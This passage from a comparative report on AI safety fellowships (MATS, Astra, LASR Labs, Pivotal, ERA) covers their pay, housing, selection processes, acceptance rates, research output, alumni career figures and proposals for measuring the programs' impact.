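Housing money also narrows the pay gap between the British programs. Pivotal gives fellows who don't live in London £2,000 for housing. This adds £222 a week and brings their total to £889, or £1,111 for senior fellows. ERA fellows get £1,000 a week and LASR Labs participants get £1,154, and both pay rent out of that. A newcomer to any of the three therefore has between about £890 and £1,150 a week for rent and other living costs. The gap is much bigger between the stipends alone, which start at £667.

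MATS is more generous than any of the other programs, even in London. According to Larkin, it gives its London fellows a housing stipend on top of their pay. Fellows at LASR Labs, also in London, may do similar research for slightly less money and have to pay rent from it.

### Why MATS cut its pay, and how it came back

MATS paid its fellows more in 2022 than any of the five programs pays now, even before adjusting for inflation. SERI offered $6,000 for completing the online training and a two-week trial project, then $16,000, or $2,000 a week, for eight weeks in Berkeley with accommodation included. By summer 2023 the rate was $40 an hour, or $1,600 for a 40-hour week. The following winter MATS cut it to $30 an hour, advertised as $12,000 for the whole program.

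The organizers made the cut after asking former fellows the lowest pay they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, but 35% said they would have come for nothing, and the average among the rest was about $21.80. The organizers chose $30 because it would have satisfied 85% of those surveyed and was still more than comparable academic programs paid. They were also short of money, and estimated that the lower rate let them take about 18 more fellows. This estimate seems to count only stipends. Cutting pay by a quarter frees enough money to pay about a third more fellows, but each extra fellow also needs a room and a desk.

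The organizers acknowledged that the survey could reach only people who had accepted the old rate, so it could not show how many others a lower rate would put off. They had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the pay. Former fellows also answered already knowing how useful the program had been. One who would have come unpaid still thought the stipend was worth having, because it showed that MATS expected to attract people with other things to do.

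Pay hardly changed for the next two years or so. A 2025 listing on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the pay as $14,400 for 12 weeks, which is still $1,200 a week. MATS paid $1,250 a week in summer 2026 and offered the autumn cohort $5,000 a month, which is the same rate if the month was again four weeks. The January 2027 cohort will get $1,600 a week, or $40 an hour for a 40-hour week, the rate MATS decided in 2023 that it did not need to pay.

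Competition may explain the increase. Constellation's Astra fellowship matched MATS's rate in winter 2023–24, so applicants had little reason to choose it over MATS for the pay. By autumn 2026, Astra was paying about $690 a week more than MATS, and the raise halves that gap. But MATS may also have had more money to spend, and the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Are the programs becoming more alike?

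Astra has moved furthest from the common format. Its first cohort, in early 2024, was very similar to MATS. When Constellation announced it, one reader asked how to choose between the two programs, and a reply said the main differences were the advisers and the location. But four researchers were mentoring in both.

Astra moved to five months in two steps. An *Astra Fellowship* listing advertised the January 2026 cohort as lasting three to six months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists a main program from 5 January to 31 March, followed by an extension to the end of June. The next cohort was set at five months from the start, with Granted AI, a grants directory, giving the dates as 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, or 21 weeks. Constellation seems to have made most of the extension part of the main program. Many MATS fellows stay longer than five months, but they have to apply again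 partway through, whereas an Astra fellow can plan for the whole period before leaving a job.

Constellation favors the longer program mainly because it expects fellows to gain more from five months immersed in its network than from doing the same work elsewhere. For the new strategy and governance stream, it wants applicants such as MATS alumni and mid-career professionals who have been through programs like ERA or Pivotal. Five months at higher pay makes sense for people who have already done a short fellowship. In this stream, at least, Astra has become partly a next step after MATS, as well as a competitor.

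The other programs still last about three months, but most have moved away from MATS's approach to housing. Astra covered housing in 2024, and ERA did so until 2026. Now MATS is the only one of the five that promises housing to all its fellows. Giving fellows cash instead is easier to administer and suits those who already have somewhere to live, but it loses the collaboration that SERI hoped would come from fellows living together.

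MATS and Astra have become more alike in how much compute they fund, and the British programs appear to offer much less. MATS offered $12,000 for its whole 12-week summer 2026 program, then $8,000 a month in the autumn, and now offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month. The weekly limit rose from about $1,000 to $2,000 to $4,000 over three consecutive cohorts. A technical fellow starting in January 2027 can spend up to $48,000 on experiments, two and a half times the stipend. Astra's limit is similar, at $15,000 a month. Pivotal offered fellows in its seventh cohort at least £2,500 each for the whole program. Unless their mentors' employers pay for more, Pivotal fellows will have to choose cheaper experiments than fellows in Berkeley.

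The British programs have been raising their pay too. Pivotal paid £5,000, about £556 a week, in early 2025. Its basic stipend has since risen by a fifth, and its senior fellows get considerably more. Its cohorts are also growing. Häberli and colleagues counted 129 alumni from seven cohorts, an average of about 18, and expected about 25 fellows in the eighth. But MATS has grown much faster, almost fourfold between the summers of 2022 and 2026. In summer 2026 it planned to take almost five times as many people as Pivotal now takes in a cohort. MATS had 631 alumni when it opened applications for 2027.

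## How do programs choose fellows and match them with mentors?

MATS, Astra, LASR Labs, Pivotal and ERA all start with a written application, then test or interview the most promising applicants. They differ mainly in when the mentor gets involved. At MATS and Pivotal, people apply to particular mentors, who help decide who gets a place. ERA and LASR Labs choose fellows before finding them supervisors. Astra admits people to broad streams, though its mentors still have a say in who gets in.

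### How MATS applicants reach a mentor

According to *MATS fellow selection*, MATS centralized part of its review for the winter 2026 cohort, then the entire first half of the selection process for the summer cohort.

For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offered seven tracks, including empirical research, theory and biosecurity. In the first form, applicants wrote two answers of 200 to 600 words, named two references and took a 20-minute test of reasoning with numbers, probabilities and shapes. Applicants who advanced in the empirical track then took one or two assessments of their programming and "research taste", their judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing.

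After that, applicants chose and ranked streams and answered each stream's own questions. Mentors often add an interview or a work test, which is a small sample of the research, before ranking the people they want. MATS makes the final match using both sides' rankings. Applicants can apply to any number of streams, and MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

Mentors want different kinds of people. One summer 2026 mentor, who works on when humans can justifiably trust AI systems, described a good fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Another stream mainly wanted solid Python skills. Interpretability streams that summer gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. A single ranking of all applicants would serve some of these mentors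 badly, which is a good reason to let them choose their own fellows.

Choosing fellows takes up mentors' time. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones and scored the remaining 1,991. In the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Across all tracks, 804 people went on to apply to streams. The streams seriously considered 519 of them, usually by inviting them to a work test or interview, and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers. Even after the central review removed nearly two-thirds of the applicants, mentors looked closely at about four people for every offer.

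MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* found that 66 of the 108 people who accepted offers joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 18 had not submitted a ranking, so the top-three share among those who had was 73%. These figures exclude applicants whom no stream selected.

### The megastream and Astra

Applicants to the megastream, MATS's pool of mentors from several organizations, submit one application and are considered for all of its mentors. This favors people who can do good research engineering on whatever project they get over people who suit one mentor's agenda. It also lets the mentors share the work of selecting fellows.

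But it can require a lot of work from applicants. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes the stream's five-hour take-home test for summer 2026. The 87 people who completed it spent about 435 hours in total, and the stream marked six of them for an offer. The rejected applicants could still get into other streams, and some did well there. By autumn 2026, MATS was calling this stream the "Anthropic Stream".

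Astra's empirical stream resembles the megastream. Constellation screens applications, gives a coding test and checks references, then gives work tests and an interview. It pairs fellows with mentors at the start of the program, when host organizations pitch projects to the fellows. In the strategy and governance stream, Constellation replaces the coding test with tasks or writing samples chosen by individual mentors. It also admits a few people to do their own strategy research, with a high bar for admission.

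For both streams, Constellation encourages applicants to include a reference from its own network. Staff can probably interpret praise more easily when they know the person giving it, but newcomers are less likely to have such a reference. MATS mentors also seem to respond to references from people they know. In the summer 2026 data, a reference from an AI safety organization was a better sign than any other type of reference that a stream would rank the applicant.

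### Choosing the fellow first

LASR Labs selects people with a skills assessment and an interview. It forms teams of three or four only after the opening week, based on the projects participants say they prefer. When it opened applications, it had not yet announced the supervisors for January 2027. The method suits people with general technical ability who like working in a team, and LASR Labs recommends the program to those who are open to many kinds of projects. The method is riskier for anyone who already has a research agenda. Supervisors don't have to read applications and can advise a whole team in one set of meetings.

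ERA also admits people before it matches them, but each fellow gets an individual project. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes an application form with short essay questions that takes about two hours. ERA interviews roughly the top 20% of applicants, then holds a shorter second interview with those it likes best and contacts their references. It looks above all for people who reason openly and admit what they don't know. After making offers, ERA helps the fellows develop their ideas and looks for mentors who know the subject. Fellows can suggest a mentor, but ERA's research managers make the final decision, and ERA doesn't promise anyone in particular. This suits someone with an unusual question of their own, if ERA can find a mentor for it.

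Pivotal used to work in much the same way, but for its fellowship in the third quarter of 2025 it switched to what it called a "mentor-first" approach, in which people apply to one or more named researchers. It wanted someone who had thought about what would be valuable to scope each project well from the start. Applicants could still ask Pivotal to match them with a mentor, but it advised those who did to apply to ERA too.

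In 2026, Pivotal's applicants answered questions for each mentor. Shortlisted applicants then did a short video interview, a mentor-specific task and a personal interview. Häberli and colleagues told applicants that a strong match with one mentor can often matter more than their overall background.

### One applicant's winter 2026 round

A blogger called yeedrag applied to four of these programs in the same season and logged the hours it took. Yeedrag had a first-author conference paper outside AI safety and had spent a summer red teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses) at an insurance company.

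| Program | Forms and essays | Tests and tasks | Interviews | Total hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 17 | 5 | None | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra | 3 | 14 | 0.5 | 17.5 | Accepted an offer |
| LASR Labs | 2 | 2 | Declined | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 2 | None | 1.5 | 3.5 | Received an offer |

The total is 45 hours rather than 47 because MATS and Astra used the same two-hour coding test. It ran on CodeSignal, a commercial testing platform, and involved changing and reorganizing existing code. Yeedrag scored 600 out of 600.

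Most of the time yeedrag spent applying to MATS went into answering questions from individual streams, which took 13 hours and led to no interviews. Their only work test, a research proposal, came from a mentor they hadn't applied to.

At Astra, yeedrag spent more time on tasks that resemble research. In one five-hour assessment, yeedrag had to come up with hypotheses on a given topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also set essay questions. Finally, a Google DeepMind researcher interviewed yeedrag for half an hour, including about seven minutes on a coding problem that yeedrag didn't finish. Another DeepMind researcher then accepted yeedrag as a fellow. At least in this round, an individual mentor chose the fellow from Astra's broad stream, much as at MATS.

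ERA's process was the shortest and yeedrag's favorite. In the first interview, applicants recorded their answers, with 30 seconds to think about each question and five minutes to respond. In the second, an interviewer asked them abstract questions for an hour. One reader wrote under *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* that they had failed at the recorded stage and weren't used to the format.

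This is one person's record, and the hours depend on how far an applicant gets. Another applicant spent even longer on MATS alone. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports 35 to 40 hours for the autumn 2026 round, including 20 to 25 writing about 4,500 words for nine streams. Eight streams rejected the applicant, and the ninth, OpenAI's safety team, made an offer after one 25-minute interview. The applicant thought about 24 hours would have been enough and advised others to choose three to five streams.

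Both of these people got further than most applicants. In summer 2026, 64% of MATS applicants never reached the stream questions, which are the longest part of the process.

### Which tests and references did programs share?

The clearest sign that programs share a selection procedure is that Astra accepted yeedrag's MATS coding score and used the same two references. Staff at the two programs must have arranged this, so it is better evidence of a connection than similar application forms. Yeedrag also found that most fellowships asked much the same questions, and mostly pasted in polished answers from the MATS application. Anthropic's own fellowship also considered some of the people who applied to MATS for summer 2026.

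The common procedure in yeedrag's account covers only MATS and Astra. The British programs had simpler selection processes. LASR Labs also used CodeSignal, but its test was different, with ten multiple-choice questions on machine learning, one algorithm problem and two tasks on older statistical methods. Yeedrag had to take it separately and scored 544. ERA gave no coding test and contacted references only after the first interview.

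By autumn 2026, MATS was testing how well applicants could write evaluations of a language model's output. Astra still had a CodeSignal round that year, according to a comment under Constellation's call for applications, but it is unclear whether the two programs still accepted each other's scores.

### Did the coding test find better researchers?

MATS has compared scores on its old coding test with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. Across three cohorts, an admitted applicant had a 70% to 78% chance of outscoring a rejected one, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to the ratings. This is partly to be expected, because most low scorers were rejected and never had the chance to be rated. The test may still have helped to rule out weak programmers, but it didn't help to choose among strong ones, and *MATS fellow selection* recommended dropping it or giving it less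 weight.

The rest of the application was only somewhat more informative. Everything MATS knew about its applicants explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors' ratings didn't visibly improve when MATS first centralized part of the review. MATS's overall scores for summer 2026 applicants were essentially uncorrelated with their results on the megastream's take-home test, although only 87 people took it, all of whom had already passed several rounds.

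Because selection is this noisy, a rejection is weak evidence of whether somebody could do the work, and it is somewhat useful to have several mentors look at the same person. The autumn 2026 applicant scored only 435 out of 600 on the new coding test and got in because one stream liked an essay.

### What are the acceptance rates?

Few programs publish both the number of applicants and the number of offers. The table gives the most recent figures and what each is based on.

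| Program | Round | Acceptance rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants |
| Anthropic Fellows | Fall 2025 | At most 1.6% | 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications |
| Pivotal | Reported April 2026 | About 3% | The program's typical rate, without counts |
| ERA | Winter 2026 | About 1% | What yeedrag recalled, without counts |
| SPAR (part-time) | Fall 2025 | 18–20% | Two estimates, without counts |

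The Anthropic figure and the higher estimate for SPAR come from *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. It also estimates 3% to 10% for full-time, paid, in-person fellowships in general, which is the best guide available for Astra and LASR Labs. MATS reports a usual range of about 4% to 7%.

The 1% acceptance rate for ERA is doubtful. If ERA had about 30 places, as it does now, that rate would mean about 3,000 applicants, well above the number that applied to MATS a few months later.

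Even the reliable rates are hard to compare. A short application form attracts more casual applicants, which lowers a program's acceptance rate even if its standards haven't risen. Many people also apply to several programs, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher than any single rate suggests.

Reapplying seems to help. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied before, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The returning applicants may have improved, but people who came close the first time are also more likely to reapply.

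### Complaints, proposals and replies

Applicants complain about repeating the same work and learning little from rejections. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow who had been rejected many times asked programs to tell people they were impressed by a profile only if they meant it. Yeedrag complained about carelessness. CHAI, the Berkeley research center, mistakenly invited every applicant for its 2026 internship to the second stage, sent rejections an hour later, and rejected people again the following week. MARS, a mostly online program, sent a rejection email that revealed the names of everyone rejected in that round.

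Programs could improve their rejection letters with little effort. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* (2026) provides ready-made texts and recommends that each program have at least two versions, with useful next steps for people at different levels. Even without individual feedback, applicants would benefit from knowing whether they had narrowly missed a place or needed more training first.

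Sharing applications would save more time but is harder to arrange. *What happens after the career advice* proposes a common application, a shared record of each candidate's history and more coordination between employers. Its author had been applying for operations jobs in effective altruism, not for fellowships, but in both cases organizations separately screen the same people for much the same skills. Fellowships could share a basic form and a coding test fairly easily, as MATS and Astra did. The questions that mentors set, which take up most of the time at MATS, would be harder to share.

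A shared test could also hurt applicants. If every program applied a strict cutoff to the same score, one bad test could keep someone out of all of them for a season. Taking separate tests is tiresome, but it gives applicants several chances, which matters because the tests predict later work so poorly.

Pivotal has responded most directly to the burden on applicants. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, it argued that low acceptance rates put people off more than they should, and offered a calculator for weighing the chance of a place against the time spent applying. Users enter how much they value an hour of that time, such as £5 if they enjoy applying or £200 if they hate it. Through this exercise, Pivotal concluded that its own form was too long. For the summer 2026 round, it cut the main part to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

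Pivotal's advice makes sense for an individual with a reasonable chance of getting in and some free time. But if everybody follows it, the number of applicants rises while the number of places stays the same, so people put more hours into applications that fail.

MATS likewise encourages people to reapply and says an earlier rejection doesn't count against them. Returning applicants can reuse some of their earlier answers, but the testing now takes longer. The autumn 2026 applicant needed about an hour and a half for the coding assessment. For the next round, MATS told empirical applicants to expect three to five hours.

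## What do fellows produce, and what do they do afterwards?

Fellows usually write up their research as a paper, report or blog post, and most of those whose later careers are known stay in AI safety. MATS, Astra and LASR Labs report that 80% to 90% of their former participants work in the field. None of them has published the same figure for similar applicants it rejected, so it is hard to tell how many participants would have entered the field without the fellowship.

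### Papers, plans and policy briefs

LASR Labs has the strictest requirement. Its teams must submit an academic-style paper by the end of the program, as a preprint (posted online before peer review), a workshop paper or a full conference paper. The program presents this as its main difference from those built around individual mentoring or open-ended exploration.

Pivotal leaves the format more open. Fellows typically write a paper or a policy brief, according to Häberli and colleagues, though blog posts are also common. Most produce 10 to 20 pages, and fellows keep ownership of their work.

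MATS doesn't require fellows to finish a paper during its main program. The two milestones are a research plan and a symposium presentation, now usually a poster. A fellow can meet both with a project that is half done or has failed, which leaves room for riskier research. This also fits the current program, since most fellows continue for months after the symposium.

*Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 individual ERA projects, seven in technical safety and the rest in governance or technical governance. One fellow studied whether a model's internal states reveal that it has recognized a test. Another, a former prosecutor, worked on the criminal liability of companies that develop dangerous AI. It would be hard to find one output format that suited both projects.

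Some of the best-known results of these programs are not academic papers, so counting papers would miss them. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra. The scenario they started there became *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake people within a few years, and they later co-founded the AI Futures Project with him.

### What the extension is for

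Ten or twelve weeks is often too short to finish a research project. When MATS interviewed fellows from its 2024 extension, they generally said they had only begun to build momentum by the end of the main program and were far from publishable results. The extension had fewer events and less contact with mentors, which left more time for experiments and writing. Many said the extension was often the only period in which they produced work that others could judge.

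About 75% of the fellows on that extension published something, including blog posts and code. MATS also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed papers, but describes it in one place as a share of those who published something and in another as a share of the whole group. The share of the whole group is therefore either about 43% or 57%.

The extension has since become the larger part of MATS, making up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program (MATS, 2026). MATS (2026) also reported that about 75% of fellows continue, for 6 to 12 months. When it opened applications for autumn 2026, MATS put that share at over 80%. Admission to the extension now involves a double-blind review of both milestones, the research plan and the poster.

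About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows have had extensions of up to six months. In the cohort before its April 2026 announcement, Pivotal accepted about 90% of the fellows who applied for one. LASR Labs aims to have the paper finished within the program, although many participants keep working with their supervisors afterwards.

A nominally three-month MATS fellowship therefore usually lasts nine to fifteen months. Comparisons of what MATS fellows and LASR participants achieve cover very different amounts of funded time.

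### Two papers from start to finish

Nina Panickssery joined Evan Hubinger's stream at MATS in summer 2023. Panickssery's work there became *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which shows how to change a language model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. In 2024, the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. According to MATS, Panickssery later joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored fellows at MATS and SPAR.

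Teams at LASR Labs spend the first week choosing projects, then have twelve weeks to produce and submit a paper. In 2024, a team supervised by Joseph Bloom wrote *A is for Absorption*, which examines a flaw in sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside language models. LASR Labs reported that workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted all five of its papers from that year.

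The two routes differ mainly in when the research question is settled. A LASR team starts with a defined project, while a MATS fellow usually starts with a mentor and works out the project with them in the first few weeks. A LASR paper also has several participants as authors, so an employer may find it harder to tell what each can do alone.

Bloom had been a MATS fellow under Neel Nanda the previous winter, so the programs are less separate than the comparison suggests, and MATS arguably deserves some of the credit for the LASR paper.

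Sometimes a program contributes more to how research is used than to the research itself. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2025 fellow credits ERA with a large effect on *Deep Ignorance*, a paper about filtering dangerous knowledge out of the text used to train AI models. Advice from the research manager, visiting speakers and other fellows persuaded the fellow to focus on showing the work to people at the leading AI companies.

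### How much do they publish?

By January 2026, MATS had supported just over 500 people, and its fellows had co-authored more than 160 papers with over 7,800 citations in total. That is about one paper for every three fellows. LASR requires one paper from each team of three or four, which gives about the same rate. The comparison is rough because some MATS fellows had only just started and others had several papers. Still, requiring a paper doesn't seem to make LASR participants more productive per head, though it makes each of them much more likely to finish with one.

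LASR's papers have also reached better venues over time. In 2023, four of its five groups had papers accepted at workshops or conferences. LASR Labs reports that half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort got into NeurIPS. It also reports three papers at that year's main conference, which is generally much harder to get into than a workshop.

In the 2024 survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, and 45% had written one. When asked about the program's effect, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. MATS combined these two answers, so the share who chose "probably" could be much lower. On a separate question, 10% said that MATS had brought their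 publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

### The published career figures

The table shows what each organization has reported about its former fellows' work.

| Source | Result | People covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 78% in alignment work | 72 respondents from the first four cohorts | Survey, 46% response |
| MATS, December 2024 | 61% full-time in AI safety | 18 of 36 fellows from the 2024 extension | Survey and interviews |
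| MATS, 2026 | About 80% in AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2025 | None given |
| Astra | Over 80% full-time in AI safety | First cohort, about 20 people | None given |
| LASR Labs | 90% went on to AI safety or security | Previous cohorts | None given |
| Pivotal | No rate | 129 alumni | Named employers |
| ERA | No rate | More than 200 alumni | Named employers |

The 78% in MATS's first survey combines 49% who were working or interning on alignment and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research is a less clear success, because the researcher may have a good grant or may be looking for a job. Only 1.4% said they worked on making AI more capable. Two more people who did such work replied too late for MATS to include them, and they would have raised the share to 4.1%.

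Of the 18 respondents to the extension survey, 61% were working full-time on AI safety five months later, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Most fellows had hoped to join the safety team of a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded. MATS partly blamed the shortage of jobs, but also considered the unemployment a partial failure of its own career support.

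MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The results, published in its selection analysis, need more caution than those from 2024. MATS's table of results by cohort shows about 95% of respondents working for an AI safety organization and about 81% for a frontier lab. Either these categories overlap heavily or the answers were miscoded, and the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for safety organizations. Nearly a third of the people in the table came from the summer 2025 cohort, so they had barely finished the program or were still on its extension. MATS recommends treating the survey as an upper bound.

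In the same survey, respondents most often said MATS had given them better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The last three mostly help fellows get hired. That can be very useful to the fellow, but it adds less to the field if another good candidate would otherwise have got the job.

Constellation lists Redwood Research, Anthropic and METR (which tests what AI models can do) among the employers of Astra's first cohort. One fellow worked with METR during the program and joined its policy team straight afterwards. The cohort had only about 20 people, so each one changes the percentage by about five points.

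Pivotal and ERA name destinations or alumni instead of publishing placement rates. Pivotal's list of destinations includes the UK AI Security Institute and GovAI, but also Anthropic's fellowship, which is another training program. ERA names 27 alumni, about one in eight of those it has supported. ERA's list is slightly out of date, since it places Claire Dennis at GovAI while the profile above the list says she has moved to Microsoft.

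Anthropic uses a narrower measure that is easier to check. It reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. This figure leaves out everyone who found a safety job elsewhere, which is why it looks much worse than 80%.

### Clay's dataset of 647 fellows

The broadest evidence comes from outside the programs. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done another fellowship before the one Clay was looking at and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 had done fellowships both before and after it.

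| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another program, since all nine programs are supposed to lead directly to a job. One reader disagreed, pointing out that a career change may take some people three months and others six. On that view, a second fellowship gives some fellows the extra time they need.

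Clay attributes the small number of MATS fellows who do another program to MATS's prestige, but extensions may also help explain it. A MATS fellow who needs six more months can usually get an extension, while an ERA fellow may have to apply elsewhere. The difference between 6.9% and 20.2% therefore doesn't show that MATS prepares people three times as well as ERA does.

Both the "before" and "after" figures are probably too low. Current participants have had no time to do another fellowship, and people often leave less prestigious programs off their LinkedIn profiles. People who don't mention their fellowship at all are missing from the data.

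Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni still work in AI safety. This matches MATS's own figure but adds little support for it, because Clay produced the estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment, without formally defining what counted as working in AI safety. Clay estimated that about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

### How solid is the 80% figure?

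More than half of MATS alumni did not answer its 2024 survey, and their answers could have changed the result a great deal. If the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not reply. About 56 of the respondents (78%) were in alignment work. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were in alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the real figure was probably somewhat below 78%.

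MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each former fellow worked, so its more recent figure of 80% may cover more people. That figure includes only those who finished before 2025, which is sensible because it gives everyone at least a year to find a job.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as working in AI safety. In the 2024 extension survey, the share is 61% if only full-time work counts and 83% if some safety-related work is enough. Astra counts full-time roles. LASR's phrase "gone on to work" could include people who took a safety job and later left the field. Fellows on a twelve-month extension or in another fellowship might also be counted, even if they haven't found a job.

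Several programs can also count the same person as a success. Jazon Szabo, one of ERA's summer 2026 fellows, had already completed both LASR Labs and MATS. All three can fairly claim Szabo as an alumnus who works in AI safety, so adding their totals would count one researcher three times.

The hardest problem in measuring these programs' effects is that they choose people who were already likely to succeed, and even a perfect survey with a strict definition wouldn't solve it. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 talent programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). She found that none had published a comparison group of any kind, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. The programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants.

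Thomas-Walters considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17, but noted that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. This is reasonable, although people willing to work unpaid wouldn't necessarily have found a mentor without MATS.

### How the same 80% can mean different things

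Suppose two programs each take 100 fellows, and two years later 80 from each are working in AI safety. The programs differ only in how many of their fellows would have been working in AI safety without a fellowship.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 100 | 100 |
| Working in AI safety after two years | 80 | 80 |
| Would have been doing so anyway | 70 | 20 |
| Added by the program | 10 | 60 |

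Program B has six times the effect of Program A, but both can advertise the same 80%. Program A might look better, because it would admit people with stronger résumés.

Program A could still be useful if it gets people into the field sooner. If the 70 who would have succeeded anyway each start six months earlier, the field gains 35 years of work. Ryan Kidd of MATS defends the program in a similar way. MATS aims mainly to accelerate people who are already promising, and Kidd argues that without such programs, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. This is plausible, but supporting it requires evidence about how long people take to find their first job, which a placement rate doesn't provide.

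The effect could also be smaller than it appears in the table. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. If employers would have found equally good people in place of half of Program A's ten extra people, the program added five researchers and changed who got the other five jobs. Programs may still save employers time by finding and testing candidates. Thomas-Walters accepts this benefit and thinks hiring managers could help measure it.

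MATS is probably somewhere between the two examples. In winter 2023–24, 37% of its fellows expected that without the program they would be doing alignment research that season, with or without a mentor. If the same 37% would have been in the field two years later without MATS, an 80% placement rate would mean the program raised the share working in the field by 43 percentage points. But plans for one winter are a poor guide to a career, because some of those who expected to take an ordinary technology job might have moved into AI safety later, and some of the unmentored researchers might have given up.

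### Following up the people who just missed a place

Thomas-Walters proposes a fairly cheap way to get better evidence. Programs could compare applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be very similar at the start, so any later difference is probably due to the program. She suggests checking who is working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision. Researchers could find most of this on public profiles, without surveying rejected applicants.

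MATS already has much of the necessary data. According to *MATS fellow selection*, it put about 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026. These people make a better comparison group than applicants who narrowly failed the central review, because those who narrowly passed it almost never got a place either. Each stream ranks its own candidates, so the fairest comparison would be between people on the same stream's list.

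The main difficulty is small sample size. If 80% of the 126 people with offers and 60% of the 63 on the waiting list ended up in AI safety, a standard statistical test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the waiting list's share were 70%, that chance would fall to about 30%. A program with 25 fellows and 25 near misses would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even the 20-point difference. Smaller programs would therefore need to combine several cohorts or pool their data with other programs.

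Readers of the proposal raised a more basic objection, that studying applicants near the cutoff reveals little about a program's value if a few exceptional fellows account for most of it. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. But she accepted that the method measures the effect on the last people admitted, which is more useful for deciding whether to add places than whether the program should exist.

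One reader proposed choosing a single MATS cohort by lottery from among good applicants, which would give stronger evidence. Kidd replied that AI may match human abilities within a few years, so every cohort matters, and that mentors are volunteers who would not accept fellows they hadn't chosen. He also said that the most important results, such as new organizations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, which would not change any cohort.

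Better evidence may already exist but be unpublished. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never released the results. He also said that MATS was working on its own updated analysis. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, responded to the proposal by publishing its impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

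### Comparing MATS with its successors

A fair comparison between MATS and newer programs would include everyone who joined, even dropouts and people who ignore surveys. It would use one definition of AI safety work and check everyone the same length of time after they started. Counting from the start matters because of MATS extensions. Twelve months after starting, many MATS fellows are still on MATS funding, while LASR participants have been looking for work, or doing it, for nine months.

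It would also have to allow for differences in whom the programs admit. In Clay's data, MATS fellows were more likely than ERA fellows to have done another fellowship first. If more MATS fellows later have safety jobs, this earlier experience may be part of the reason.

Applicants who narrowly miss MATS may go to Pivotal or Astra instead, which further complicates the study. They might then do almost as well as MATS fellows, even if all three programs were very effective. The study would therefore measure how much better MATS is than the next option. To draw conclusions about fellowships in general, researchers would need to record what each rejected applicant did next.

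People who receive offers from two programs would make a particularly good comparison, since both programs judged them good enough. Their choice between the offers isn't random, and there may be few of them in any one season, though the number will grow as more programs recruit from the same applicants. Finding them would require programs to share their admissions records. Kairos is building a database that could be used for this, Talent Commons, in which participants and job applicants can agree to have their information shared.

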